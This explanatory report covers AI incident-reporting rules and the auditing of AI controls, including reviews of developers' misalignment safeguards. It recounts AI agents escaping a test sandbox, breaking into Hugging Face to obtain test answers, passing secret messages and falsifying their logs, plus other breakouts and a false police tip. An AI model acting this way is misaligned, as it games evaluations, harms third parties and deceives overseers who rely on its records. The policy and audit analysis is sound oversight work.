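Article 55 does not set a reporting deadline in days. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* lists the deadlines in a voluntary code of practice. A company that signs the code has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. It then sends updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. The page limit is unlikely to trigger these requirements, because the fault was in a setting and not in the underlying model.

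Under SB 53, a critical safety incident is one of the following:

- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, that results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or injury
- a frontier model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and outside a test designed to provoke the deception.

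A wrong benefit refusal does not come close to any of these, and the office isn't a frontier developer. The law does let members of the public report critical safety incidents to the state, according to the law firm O'Melveny. Their reports may be useful, since outsiders often notice a failure first.

### Whether Article 73 covers the refusals

The 30 refusals are hardest to classify under Article 73. A reviewer confirmed each one, so the AI caused the harm only indirectly, but an indirect link is sufficient under the European Commission's draft guidance. The law firm Latham & Watkins reports that the draft's examples include a loan denial and a wrong medical analysis that does harm only after a clinician acts on it. According to Hunton, another law firm, an incident or malfunction under the draft may include misclassifications, large drops in accuracy and unexpected behaviour. An AI that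 ignores everything after page 30 fits that description fairly well.

It is less clear that the refusals broke EU law intended to protect fundamental rights. A mistake about one document may not be enough to break it. The argument that they did would be stronger if most of the 30 claimants were disabled people with long medical files, because the page limit might then amount to discrimination.

The guidance that might settle such questions appears to be still a draft as of early December 2026, although the Act required it by 2 August 2025. The European Commission published the draft on 26 September 2025 and took comments until 7 November, according to its consultation notice, *AI Act* (2025). The draft indicates how the Commission reads the law, but providers can't be sure that the final version will keep its examples. The law firm Freshfields points out that the draft also covers only Article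 73, not the separate duty for general-purpose models.

Article 73 is unlikely to bind the provider of a benefits system before December 2027. If it did apply, the provider would have to report as soon as it had established that the AI probably caused the incident, and no later than 15 days after the provider or, where applicable, the deployer became aware of the incident. The clerk noticed the letter on 2 November, so the cautious deadline is 17 November, even though nobody knew on 2 November how many people the fault had affected. The text reproduced by the Future of Life Institute allows an incomplete first report for this reason. The provider could report the known facts on 4 November and add the number of wrong refusals later. The authority then has seven days to take appropriate measures.

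The report normally goes to the national authority where the incident occurred. But if the provider had built the benefits system on its own general-purpose model, the report would go to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) lists this among the changes in the Digital Omnibus. The contract should state who decides whether an incident is reportable, who sends the report and to which authority. Otherwise the office and the provider could each assume that the other was handling it and miss the 15-day deadline.

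### The Hugging Face breach

A much larger case showed that a major incident can fall outside a reporting law. In June and July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, explain that OpenAI's researchers had switched off the filters that normally block such activity and confined the models to a sandbox, an isolated test environment without internet access. Apparently without being told to, the models escaped, reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, to get the answers to the test.

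Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion on its own, days before OpenAI connected it to the test, according to the broadcaster KQED. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July and attributed it to an autonomous AI agent. On 21 July OpenAI announced that the agents were its own. They ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a powerful unreleased model.

OpenAI published a report and let two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, investigate. They published their own report in late August. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, describes a swarm of agents that left one another secret messages and falsified parts of their own activity logs. About 1,200 agents found the message board and 700 joined the attack.

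The investigation covered only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had detected irregular activity in May. The researchers also agreed not to examine how well the company's safeguards had worked, or how well it had investigated and fixed the problem. Their findings are good evidence of what the agents did, but don't show what OpenAI knew in May or whether it could have stopped the breach.

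### Why California did not require a report

Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services told a California legislative committee hearing on 10 August that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53. A spokesperson for the office later told Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

Arnold and Llerena's July analysis helps explain this. Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident require actual harm, such as an injury, and nobody had reported any. Only the deception category could apply, and only if the breach met every part of it. The agents had arguably deceived their developer by going around its restrictions, and the test was designed to measure hacking skill, not to provoke deception. But it was doubtful that the breach showed a materially higher risk of mass deaths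 or a billion dollars in damage.

The finding that agents had falsified their logs strengthens the case for deception, but it doesn't settle the question of catastrophic risk. The committee held its hearing before that finding came out, so the officials may have had less evidence than the public has now.

Arnold and Llerena object that the law requires a company to send a report only if its model deceived someone, but officials need the report to investigate whether it did. Even a mandatory report would have contained little more than the date and a short summary.

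Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee, said it was "unclear" whether any company was complying with SB 53. California's attorney general has since announced an investigation into the breach. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, believes that SB 1047, an earlier bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered the breach. OpenAI opposed SB 1047 but now wants SB 53 strengthened. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that the company wants the law to cover conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information. That wording closely fits the Hugging Face breach, but it would not cover the false homicide tip that Claude sent to the Philadelphia police, because Claude used a public form.

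### What OpenAI told the EU

OpenAI reported the breach to the EU's AI Office. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, argue that the company had to report this breach but may not have to report future ones. Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*, think it unclear whether OpenAI had to report even this breach, since it did not obviously cause any of the four harms in the Act's definition of a serious incident. The Commission has said that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but only in non-binding guidance.

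It is also unclear whether Article 55 covers models that are still in testing. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* points out that the article applies once a model is on the market, and that OpenAI said the model chiefly responsible was an internal research model it never released. The Act exempts research, testing and development before release, but not testing in real-world conditions. MLex (2026) reports that lawmakers and lawyers are unsure how this applies when a model escapes a contained test and affects real systems. If GPT-5.6 Sol was on the EU market at the time, its part in the breach could have brought the incident under Article 55.

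According to Fischer and Presta, the AI Office judged OpenAI's disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. But in December a Commission spokesperson said that it had "only sent requests for information" to OpenAI and Anthropic and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The questions cover how many incidents happened, where they affected the EU and what the companies have changed in response (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Formal proceedings could begin in December or January, and a fine could reach 3% of a company's yearly sales.

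OpenAI has formally reported some incidents but not others. Outside researchers discovered that its agents had broken out and taken over a German wiki, and OpenAI filed an EU incident report. For the RubyGems incident, it was in contact with the AI Office but filed no formal report, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. After an OpenAI agent breached the statistics portal of Australia's Medicare system, the company waited a month and then emailed a general public inbox. It later apologised and said it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. Google took nearly two months to tell the public that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside lab's test, and did so only when a newspaper asked. Fischer and Presta use the Medicare and Gemini cases to argue that companies currently decide for themselves how, when and what to report.

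### GovAI's recommendations

The research organisation GovAI drew on the Hugging Face case for a policy brief in September 2026. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* points out that the public has learned of recent incidents from researchers, government evaluators, hacked companies and the AI developers' own announcements. If mandatory reporting worked well, it should have revealed at least some of them. The brief recommends that policymakers:

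1. extend mandatory reporting to near misses
2. include incidents during training, evaluation and internal use
3. require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses
4. require more reliable ways of tracing an agent to whoever is responsible for it
5. specify which data developers must preserve
6. pilot safe harbours, which give a company some legal protection if it reports early and candidly
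7. require developers to plan how they will fix failures, check that they do so, and share the lessons across the industry.

Several of these would have helped in the Hugging Face case. Reliable tracing might have identified OpenAI's agents before 21 July. An independent investigator with legal powers could have asked about the irregular activity in May, whereas METR and Redwood had to accept the limits that OpenAI set. EU law doesn't require an outside investigation either, and it doesn't make developers routinely share what they learn.

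The recommendations respond to gaps in the current rules, and other high-risk industries have similar practices. However, nobody has tested this set of recommendations on AI developers, so its benefits are reasonable to expect but unproven.

### Over-reporting, cost and liability

Near misses are valuable because they reveal a weakness before anyone gets hurt, but there can be many of them. Reviewers at the benefits office stop 300 serious errors a month, all of them near misses. At half an hour per report, writing them up would take 150 hours, more than one reviewer works in a month. Twenty such offices would send 72,000 reports a year, and a regulator could easily overlook the few that revealed a new danger. GovAI's proposal is aimed at frontier developers, whose automated checks may block far more actions than that.

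The office could send a monthly count of ordinary near misses by type and write individual reports only for new kinds of fault or cases where luck prevented the harm. For example, it would write a report if a clerk had happened to open page 31, but would only count a reviewer's correction of a familiar kind of arithmetic error.

Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* favours a narrow law based on demonstrated rather than hypothetical risks, and expects SB 53's reports to give policymakers the information they need to refine the law. A narrow law is also easier for companies to follow. But SB 53 can't supply much information if its reporting threshold excludes most incidents, and Fischer and Presta find that no breakout so far has clearly met that threshold.

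Arnold and Llerena suggest several ways to reduce the burden of a wider reporting duty. A company dealing with an emergency could send a short notice first and the details later. Less urgent events could go into periodic reports, and companies could combine and anonymise some of them. Arnold and Llerena also warn against linking a reporting duty to risk assessments without minimum standards for the assessments, because a company could then avoid reporting by looking less carefully for risks.

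Liability is harder to deal with. A candid report explains which safeguard failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew. Hoefer points out that such a report could be as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to someone trying to prevent the next incident. A company's lawyers will therefore want it to contain as little as possible. Voluntary reporting adds to the problem because the companies that disclose the most attract the most scrutiny.

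According to act legal, the Commission states that a report under Article 55 is not an admission of wrongdoing. That may reassure some companies, but it wouldn't necessarily stop a claimant from using the facts in the report. A safe harbour could go further by reducing penalties or restricting the use of reports in court. If it were too generous, it could protect a company that had ignored obvious warnings, or leave victims without compensation. A sensible pilot would reduce fines for prompt and complete reports while leaving victims free to sue on other evidence. It could compare how many incidents companies report, and how soon, with and without the protection.

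### The US federal process

No US federal law clearly requires companies to report AI breakouts, but in October 2026 the government began setting up a reporting process. The White House's new Super Intelligence Force said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and act quickly to remedy any harm. At its first formal meeting, it assigned Emil Michael, a senior official at the Department of War, to work out how labs should report breaches, hacks and other incidents. Hoefer reports that NIST, the NSA and CISA published their voluntary practices for incident readiness and response the next day.

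Under the practices, a "super intelligence control incident" occurs when an agent does something significant that nobody told it to do and that undermines the rules, controls or security measures meant to keep it to its task or under human oversight. The incident counts even if it affects nobody outside the developer. An ordinary cybersecurity incident is defined by its target, a computer system or its data, and a control incident by its source, the AI, so one event can be both, as the Hugging Face breach was.

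This definition is much easier to meet than the one in SB 53, because it requires no injury and no proof of catastrophic risk. It excludes cases caused primarily by an attacker's instructions, so if an agent obeyed commands that someone hid in an email, the organisation would have a security incident but not a control incident. The 30 wrong refusals don't qualify either, because the AI stayed within its instructions but received too few pages.

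The agencies separately define a control near miss as an event that did not become an incident but created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one. If an agent tries to leave its sandbox and a firewall stops it, the developer could report this as a near miss without reporting every harmless command that its filters block. However, "reasonably foreseeable" still leaves a lot to the developer's judgement.

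Developers can share information about incidents and near misses with all three agencies. Under the practices, they should also preserve evidence, reconstruct what the agents did, keep tamper-resistant logs and look for root causes. Afterwards, they should write a report and strengthen their controls before the system resumes operation. Following this advice would fill some of the gaps left by the OpenAI investigation, but it is voluntary. The task force's demand for immediate disclosure sounds stricter, but its effect will depend on the process that Michael designs.

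### Reporting beyond frontier developers

SB 53 and the RAISE Act cover only frontier developers. California's threshold is a model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and developers with over $500 million in annual revenue have extra duties. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, argue that such thresholds miss many of the risks of AI agents. They cite a University of Toronto demonstration that publicly available models running on local machines could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads. They would base the rules on how much autonomy an agent has, where people use it and which tools it can control.

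Developers of open-weight models can't see how other people use the models, so a reporting duty that falls only on developers would miss most incidents involving them. Matias and Zhang therefore want reports from the whole supply chain, including the companies that build and deploy agents. They also recommend making reports less burdensome to file, because the RAISE Act gives some organisations a reason to avoid reporting.

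They point out two further obstacles. There are no agreed standards for incident reports or for the analysis that follows, which makes reports hard to rely on. Training can also reward models for misleading testers and investigators, and there is no known reliable way to prevent this. The falsified logs in the Hugging Face case show why it is risky to base an incident report on records that the agent itself could alter.

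The main argument against a wider duty is that it would burden small organisations, many of which have nobody who could write a technical report. A regulator could reduce this burden by asking deployers only to describe briefly what went wrong and whom it affected. The provider would then add the model version, the likely cause and the number of other customers at risk.

A reporting system limited to frontier AI leaves out cases like the benefits office's, where an AI could wrongly refuse thousands of people without coming near the thresholds in California or New York. Without waiting for a new law, the office can put a duty to exchange incident reports into its contract with the provider. It can also submit an anonymised account of the 30 refusals to the AI Incident Database, where other public offices could learn to check their own page limits.

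## Auditing the controls

The benefits office has raised its page limit and recorded the 30 wrong refusals as an incident, but so far only the people who run its controls have judged whether those controls work. In an audit, someone who neither built nor runs the controls judges them against criteria set in advance. The rule that no refusal goes out until a reviewer has read the claimant's documents is a usable criterion because an auditor can check whether reviewers followed it. An auditor can't use "Reviewers take appropriate care" as a criterion unless the office defines what careful reviewers do.

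### Four ways to test a control

Auditors have four basic methods. The simplest is inquiry, asking people how the control works. A candid reviewer might mention that four people now do the work of ten, which you wouldn't learn from a policy document. But people often describe the rule instead of what they do, and a manager may not know that the screen stops at page 30.

Observation means watching the control in use. An auditor who sat beside a reviewer for a morning would see what is on the screen and how long each claim takes. However, most people are more careful when an auditor is watching, and one morning is weak evidence about the rest of the year.

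Inspecting records lets the auditor check how the control worked on days when nobody was observing it. The auditor samples refusals from the whole period and checks the log for who confirmed each one, when, and how long after opening the file.

The last method is reperformance, in which the auditor independently carries out the control again. The auditor takes claims that the office has refused, reads the documents, decides each claim without seeing what the AI or the reviewer decided, and then compares the results. The auditor has to work from the original files, because an auditor using the reviewers' screen would also miss page 31.

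AS 2201, the US standard for auditing companies' financial controls, ranks four ways of testing a control from the weakest evidence to the strongest: inquiry, observation, inspection of relevant documents, and re-performance of the control. It also states that inquiry alone is not enough to conclude that a control is effective.

Auditors can also use reperformance to check the figures in a report. In a review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) found that the company's summary of a staff survey counted one missing answer as a negative one. An auditor can find such a mistake by counting the answers again, but not by reading the summary alone.

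### What a clean sample proves

Suppose the auditor inspects 60 randomly chosen refusals and finds that reviewers followed the rule every time. By the rule of three, they could still be breaking it in about 5% of all cases, at 95% confidence. The exact limit, p, is the failure rate at which the chance of drawing 60 good records, (1 − p)⁶⁰, is 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) = 4.9%

The office sends about 15,000 refusals a month, so reviewers could have broken the rule in as many as about 730 of them. Even one or two failures in the sample raise that limit considerably.

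| Failures in 60 records | Highest failure rate at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9% |
| 1 | 7.7% |
| 2 | 10.1% |

Audits of financial controls commonly test a sample of 25. Even if the sample contains no failures, it rules out only failure rates above 11%. That may be acceptable for a control on office expenses, but it is weak evidence that reviewers protect people from losing their rent money.

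The result also depends on what the auditor counts as a failure. In the earlier example, four overworked reviewers opened every file in June and confirmed refusals within seconds. If a failure means that nobody opened the file, all 60 records pass, because the software doesn't let reviewers skip that step. If it means a review of less than a minute, most records fail. If the auditor decides the 60 claims again to look for wrong refusals, the sample will contain none about two times in three, because only about 95 of the month's 15,000 refusals were wrong. For errors this rare, it would be better to plant known errors or supervise the office's own test.

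A sample spread over a long period can miss a short failure. If an auditor takes five records from each month of the year, and reviewers broke the rule in 20% of June's cases but at no other time, all five June records will look fine about one time in three. An auditor who knows about a change in staffing or software should take extra records from the weeks after it.

A sample from the log, however large, cannot reveal an event that nobody logged. If the case software fails for a day and staff write 60 refusals in a word processor, those refusals have no log entries for the auditor to sample. The auditor therefore needs to sample in both directions. Tracing log entries to the letters checks whether the entries are real, and tracing letters, complaints or payments back to the log checks whether it is complete.

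Even the second test would probably miss a gap this small. If 60 of 50,000 letters have no log entry, a random sample of 60 letters will include at least one of them only about 7% of the time. The auditor should also check the log's total against the postal service's count.

An outsider's request for records can be useful even before the outsider reads them. Anthropic noticed a gap in its first search while assembling files for METR, according to its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

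### Internal audit, external audit and certification

| | Who does the work | Who receives the result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal audit | Employees or a hired firm, independent of the managers they examine | The board and senior managers | Outsiders may never see the findings |
| External audit | An outside organisation | Often customers, regulators or the public | The auditor may lack access or depend on the client's fees |
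| Certification | An outside body that checks against a published standard | Anyone who sees the certificate | The standard may not cover the control in question |

In a December 2025 paper, Gomez and colleagues show how frontier AI companies could set up internal audits. The head of internal audit reports to the board, so a manager whose controls perform badly cannot quietly drop the findings. An in-house team knows the organisation well and can examine sensitive material without sending it outside, but the public may see this as "marking one's own homework". Staff who join the audit team from a safety team might have to audit controls they helped design, unless they wait for a cooling-off period.

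A hired firm looks more independent, but it may have its own conflict of interest if it also sells the client advice or software. Gomez and colleagues think the best balance is an internal head of audit who brings in outside specialists. They base this on professional standards and practice in banking and other industries, and have not compared results at AI companies. Still, the arrangement would suit the benefits office, because public offices often have internal auditors who understand records and payments but not AI.

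An auditor's conclusion can carry one of two levels of assurance. With reasonable assurance, the auditor has enough evidence to make a positive statement, such as "the review of refusals operated effectively from January to June", with high confidence but no guarantee. With limited assurance, the auditor has done less work or seen less evidence, and typically says only that they found nothing to suggest the control had failed. Readers can easily mistake the second statement for the first. An auditor who only read policies and interviewed two managers could truthfully report finding no problems with the June reviews.

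Gomez and colleagues say an auditor needs a minimum level of access to give reasonable assurance. If a company will not show the auditor its technical records, even under strict security, they say the auditor should give only limited assurance and explain how the missing evidence affects the conclusion. A buyer who receives an audit report should therefore check the level of assurance, the period covered, the size and source of the samples, and any records the auditor asked for but did not get.

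Other industries usually audit high-risk areas about once a year. That would be too slow for the benefits office, where one staffing decision undid a control within weeks. Gomez and colleagues describe two faster options. A rapid review takes six to eight weeks and gives limited assurance. In continuous auditing, software tests records as they arrive. The office could use it to alert the auditor on any day when reviewers average less than two minutes per claim. But somebody then has to audit the software, which Gomez and colleagues call a potential "infinite regress".

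### Tests for an AI developer's controls

An appendix to the same paper lists evidence that an auditor would need for reasonable assurance at each stage of an AI model's life, with an example of a test for each item. These are some of the tests most relevant to controls:

| Evidence | Example of a test |
|---|---|
| Safety framework, which sets limits on capabilities and the safeguards required | Find documented cases in which the framework stopped or materially changed a decision |
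| Minutes of the board and risk committee | Check whether the company released a model despite unresolved safety concerns or dissent |
| Numerical limits on acceptable risk | Compare the limits with actual release decisions and look for breaches |
| Stored copies of the model | Verify that the model in use is the one that passed the safety tests |
| Full reports of simulated attacks | Check that fixes address the cause of a weakness and not just the particular prompt that exposed it |
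| Security and activity logs | Investigate near misses in which a control blocked an attack |
| Incident reports | Verify that incidents led to changes in the model, the controls or the policy |

The first test is the most revealing, because a framework that has never changed a decision may be no more than a document. But an auditor who finds no such case can't tell whether the framework is useless or the company never came close to its limits. The auditor can look at the decisions nearest to a limit and ask what the framework required and who checked. If no decision has come close, only a drill, like the benefits office's test of its 39-error threshold, can show whether people would follow the framework.

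A changed decision is not enough to show that a control works. Ajeya Cotra, who works with METR, notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing down part of their training to improve safety after recent incidents (Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*). An auditor would want dated records showing whether a safety framework required the slowdown or managers chose it for other reasons. If managers chose it themselves, the framework might not lead to a slowdown next time.

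These tests cover how controls operate as well as how they are designed, because an organisation can document its controls well and still fail to follow them. Gomez and colleagues cite the credit agency Equifax, which had documented risk registers and incident procedures before its 2017 data breach but had failed to patch known vulnerabilities. An auditor who checked only how responsibilities were assigned might have passed the company.

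The paper also gives an invented example of an audit finding. A company's incident logs keep too little of each conversation for a later investigation, because routine deletion removes important data before the investigation starts. The auditor rates the finding "medium", explains that the company may repeat failures it can't investigate, and recommends keeping flagged sessions for longer, for example 90 days. Management responds by naming the person responsible and setting a due date. The auditor must then check that the company made the change, because management's response is only a commitment to make it.

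The appendix illustrates a method that has not been tested. Nobody has shown that companies that pass these tests have fewer or less serious failures. Few outsiders could run most of the tests today, because they require meeting minutes, logs and models that companies keep private.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

METR's reviews of Anthropic show the difference between a full audit and what outsiders can usually do. Anthropic publishes risk reports arguing that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Part of its August *Risk Report* (2026) covers misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its developers did not intend. The argument has eight main claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that severe misalignment is unlikely to have escaped notice, and that the company's safeguards would probably limit the harm from several kinds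 of misalignment. For misalignment that is both unknown and pervasive, Anthropic claims only that its safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe.

METR published its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* on 20 October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) call the review "relatively lightweight". They had access only to the internal version of the report, which Anthropic wrote about itself and which contains material missing from the public version. They did not test the monitoring or draw their own sample of the models' activity.

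Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk being low. But they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and gave less weight to the safeguards and to the training meant to align the models. They judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

The review is therefore not good evidence that Anthropic's controls work, because a model that can't do catastrophic harm poses little risk whether or not anyone monitors it. Developers are trying to make each model more capable than the last, so limited capability will eventually stop keeping the risk low. Keeping it low will then depend more on the controls, and the review provides little evidence that they would be enough.

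The internal version included examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public, and these also led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. This is one case, and companies can have good reasons for withholding examples of a security weakness. But a company that edits its own evidence has more reason to remove embarrassing examples than flattering ones, so readers should be cautious about a control when much of the evidence for it is missing.

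The public version did disclose some failures. According to thezvi's summary in *Anthropic Risk Report*, it includes an instance of "unmonitored unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources", which is a gap in monitoring coverage.

In its May review of the February report's section on whether AI could automate research, METR also agreed that the risk was very low but rejected Anthropic's evidence for that conclusion. The reviewers would probably have disagreed if they had relied only on that evidence, which included a small staff survey with badly framed questions. They agreed because of other evidence, including METR's own tests of the model. An audit report should judge the conclusion and the evidence separately, because a company can be safe for reasons unrelated to the control it is describing.

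With more access, reviewers can reach more specific conclusions. In November METR examined the August report's section on automated research, this time with a private version of the report and extensive additional data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agrees that the catastrophic risk was low, but adds that the models of 15 July may plausibly have already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. This matters to anyone relying on that threshold, because a late warning leaves less time to strengthen the safeguards.

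### Independence, access and confidentiality

Anthropic had the right to veto the October review or remove any part of it. Anthropic removed nothing, and METR says it made only minor changes after the company's comments and did not alter its conclusions. The veto still matters because the public can't see a review that a company has blocked. If companies block the worst reviews, the published ones will be more favorable than the typical review, even if they are entirely honest.

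The company has since given up this veto. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), a team from METR now has access similar to an employee's. Сизов reports that the six researchers have company laptops, office space and internal tools, and that Anthropic encourages staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues. Anthropic can still require METR to remove information in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of how it builds its models. METR may say publicly whether it considers a removal justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the removed material.

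Anthropic gives two valid reasons for keeping some information private: it could help malicious users, or it is commercially sensitive, such as details of computing power and training. An auditor's description of a gap in the benefits office's fraud checks would help fraudsters, and a full list of the claims in the sample would expose people's medical records. But commercial secrecy can also protect a company from criticism, and outsiders can't easily tell which purpose a particular redaction serves.

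METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) was the first large assessment done with employee-like access. METR reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative from the public version. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, which is good practice for any auditor. But readers must largely trust METR's judgement, and METR says that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations.

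Cotra argues that this kind of trust is a poor foundation for safety standards. Cotra considers companies' current claims about losing control of AI too vague to verify, and says outside investigators should first produce more evidence and publish as much of it as possible. Other companies could then copy methods that work, independent scientists could join the debate, and the public could tell a rigorous evaluator from a friendly one. Cotra accepts that full openness is impossible. In its own investigation of the Hugging Face breach, METR described its methods but did not include the prompts or code it used.

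Another objection is that METR is too close to Anthropic. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre which also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit, and also that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic could take away any authority METR has.

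The point about authority is the strongest of these. Anthropic compares the arrangement with bank supervision, but unlike a bank, an AI company can end the arrangement, because it is voluntary. The social ties are a reason for caution but don't show that METR's findings are wrong. Its reviews have been more critical than one would expect from a captured evaluator. Six people may be able to test a few important controls, but they could hardly examine everything a large AI developer does.

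Money creates a similar problem. Anthropic says that evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially, but it is paying the consulting firm Accenture to place evaluators inside Anthropic, according to *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026). Anthropic says that pooled or government funding would be better. Payment alone doesn't discredit the work, since companies in most industries pay their own auditors. But those auditors usually have to follow professional standards and answer to a regulator, and AI evaluators don't yet have such standards.

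Organizations can give auditors access without letting information leak. Gomez and colleagues suggest using secure rooms or computers from which nobody can copy data, limiting how long access lasts, and showing more sensitive material to fewer people. For example, OpenAI let Apollo Research read a limited number of its models' private reasoning traces for a set period. The benefits office could let an auditor read complete claim files on the office's own computers, and then publish the sample sizes, the failures and how the files were selected, without personal details.

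### New York City's audits of hiring tools

New York City was the first place to require bias audits of commercial AI systems. Since July 2023, its Local Law 144 has required employers who use certain automated hiring tools to get an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary and notify applicants. The auditor calculates an impact ratio, which is the tool's selection rate for one group divided by its rate for the group it selects most often. If a tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. US employment regulators often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a possible sign of discrimination, but the city's law sets no minimum ratio.

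For *Null Compliance* (2024), an early study by Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 155 student investigators checked the websites of 391 employers and found only 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. The researchers could not tell how many of the other employers were breaking the law requiring these documents, because it applies only if a tool substantially assists or replaces human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs does. An employer could conclude that its recruiters gave other factors at least as much weight as the tool, and publish nothing. An untested claim of human oversight could therefore exempt a tool from the audit requirement.

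Almost all the published audits reported impact ratios above 0.8. The tools may have treated applicants fairly, or employers with worse results may have chosen not to publish them. The published audits, like the reviews that a company can veto, are not a random sample.

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller reported on its audit of the city department that enforces the law. The department had checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The state's auditors checked the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. This is a good example of reperformance, because repeating the checks revealed a weakness that could not be found in the department's own records.

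The department also relied mainly on complaints and had received only two about hiring tools. To find out why, the auditors called the city's 311 helpline posing as members of the public with a complaint about such a tool, and about three quarters of their calls never reached the right department. The small number of complaints was therefore no evidence that employers were obeying the law. Applicants were also unlikely to complain about a tool if the employer had not told them about it.

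### The audit duty in Illinois

In July 2026, the governor of Illinois signed SB 315, the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers of the most powerful ("frontier") AI models, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audits start in 2028. The law would not cover the benefits office or most other organisations that only use AI.

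The law will probably avoid New York's worst problem because there are only a few large frontier developers, and they are well known. A company that skipped its audit would be much easier to notice than an employer that quietly decided its hiring tool was out of scope. The quality of the audits is less certain. Unless auditors agree by 2028 on which records to sample, which failures to count and how much access they need, two auditors could disagree about the same company as widely as the city and the state did about those 32 employers.

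## Comparing organisations by their lifecycle and incident records

An audit covers one organisation, but a ministry that runs 20 benefits offices will want to know which control their AI best. It would probably compare them in a table with one row per office. Some columns would show lifecycle features, meaning how an office governs its AI at each stage, such as "has human oversight" or "monitored after deployment". Others would show incident features, meaning what went wrong, such as the number of incidents and who noticed them. Researchers usually fill in such tables from news reports, index makers from company documents and surveys, and regulators from official forms.

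A feature is valid if it measures what its name suggests, and reliable if two people who read the same evidence enter the same value. The table must also distinguish "no" from "unknown". Common features have problems in all three areas.

| Feature | Validity | Reliability | Missing data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has human oversight | 37 seconds per claim counts the same as three minutes | Coders may disagree about occasional spot checks | Public documents rarely give the reviewers' workload |
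| Monitored after deployment | A chart of response times counts the same as expert rechecks | Coders may disagree about complaint handling | Offices may monitor without publishing anything |
| Number of incidents | It depends on detection as well as on failures | A repeated failure can count once or many times | Nobody recorded the failures that nobody noticed |
| Date of deployment | The system may have changed completely since then | First use, full rollout and latest version all qualify | Suppliers may not announce every update |

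### Yes-or-no items

Suppose eight of the 20 offices state that they monitor their AI, two state that they don't, and ten say nothing. The true share that monitors could be from 40% to 90%. A table that treats silence as "no" gives 40%, and a silent office could improve its score by adding a sentence about monitoring to its website.

Offices that truthfully answer "yes" when asked whether they monitor their AI may do so in very different ways. One might have experts recheck 500 random claims a month, while another tracks only how quickly the AI responds. It would be more informative to record what each office measures, how small a change it could detect and when someone last tested the monitoring. For the first office, the entry might be "would detect a doubling of the error rate in about five months; last tested in June". Yes-or-no answers also stop being useful for comparison once nearly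 every office answers "yes".

### When more incidents mean better detection

Suppose one firm has 60 incidents in a year and detects 80% of them, so it logs 48. Another has 200 incidents, detects 10% and logs 20. Ranking the firms by logged incidents would make the second look safer, although it had more than three times as many incidents.

The same thing can happen within one organisation. If an office cuts its incidents from 100 to 50 a year and raises its detection rate from 20% to 60%, its log grows from 20 entries a year to 30. A manager whose bonus depended on a low count would have a financial reason not to improve detection.

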